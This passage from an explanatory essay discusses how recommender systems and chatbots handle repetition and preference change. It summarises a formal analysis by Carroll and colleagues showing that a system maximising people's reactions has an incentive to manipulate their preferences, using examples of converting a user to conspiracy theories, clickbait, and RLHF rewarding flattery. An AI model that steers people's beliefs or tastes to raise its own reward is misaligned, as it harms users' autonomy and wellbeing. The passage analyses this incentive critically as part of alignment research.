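A chatbot could apply the same rule to everything it had shown a person that month, giving older outputs less weight. The spacing policies described earlier could set how quickly that weight falls. The hard part is measuring similarity in a way that matches what bores people, since two replies can share no sentences and still have the same cheerful opening and closing question. As with the rota of songs, people would also get their favourite less often.

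In Roy and colleagues' human study, readers preferred summaries tailored to a described shopper's needs over generic ones in 69.9% of comparisons. The study tested relevance rather than repeated use, so their results don't show whether variety keeps people interested. Random variation in timing, which the bandit models also need, would at least produce data for estimating r(x, h).

### When the system can change its audience

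All of these remedies give later reactions more weight. A system trained on later reactions can improve its score either by making better outputs or by changing people so that they like its existing outputs.

Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, which can change both the state of the world and the person's cognitive state θ. This cognitive state determines the reward function by which the person judges what happens. The system influences a person if their θ develops differently than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that maximizes it influences them.

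By this definition, ordinary exposure effects also count as influence. A song changes listeners' reward function when they come to like it more or get sick of it.

Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible reward functions, where the change from the first to the second is permanent. They prove that a system that maximizes the sum of the person's reactions as they occur will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and can get a higher average reaction per step after the change than it ever could without it. Even a small gain is enough. If steering a listener towards a new genre lowers their enjoyment by 30 points in total and then raises it by 0.1 for every song, the gains make up for the loss after 300 songs.

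Planning over a short horizon doesn't remove the incentive either. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, even though clickbait makes people trust its recommendations less. A longer horizon would reveal this loss of trust, and Carroll and colleagues say that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should judge, and find a problem with each. Two of their examples show most of the difficulty. In one, a system could convert Bob to conspiracy theories. In the other, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

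| Objective | Whose preferences count | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts Bob if there are more than two rounds |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts Bob even in a single round |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, though he is miserable |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Still chooses clickbait |
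| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Still makes Derek a poet, and can't help people improve on their natural preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if they change only as they would have without the system | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Privileged reward | One set, chosen as the right one | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
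| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | Permits only doing nothing for Bob |

Carroll and colleagues place standard reinforcement learning from human feedback closest to final reward, since raters judge an answer after it may have flattered or persuaded them. The last rating in the repeated evaluation technique is similar, because people give it after repeated exposure may have changed their reaction. Using that rating seems harmless for car interiors, because people who come to like an unusual dashboard have lost little. For Bob, final reward is the worst choice in the table because it ignores his initial objection.

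Initial reward seems safer because it gives the system no credit for winning people over, but it can prevent changes that people would welcome. If Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, a system that uses his initial preferences would try to convert him back. Retraining the reward model regularly may not help, because once Bob has been converted back, he will tell the developer that he wants more conspiracy theories.

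We can't tell from the mathematics which changes are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the numbers in Bob's case could also describe a story in which the influence seems desirable, such as a student who resents difficult music at first and is later grateful for the lessons. They don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people often help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it.

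Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious of the objectives that still allow influence. It requires every version of the person to consider the system at least as good as no system. If silence scores 0, the jingle and item B from the first section both pass. A listener new to both would value ten plays of the jingle at 80 and ten of B at 50, while the same listener, after hearing both many times, would value them at 20 and 70. The two versions disagree about which item to play, and the rule gives no way to choose between them. Asking the listener in advance would just give the new listener's answer.
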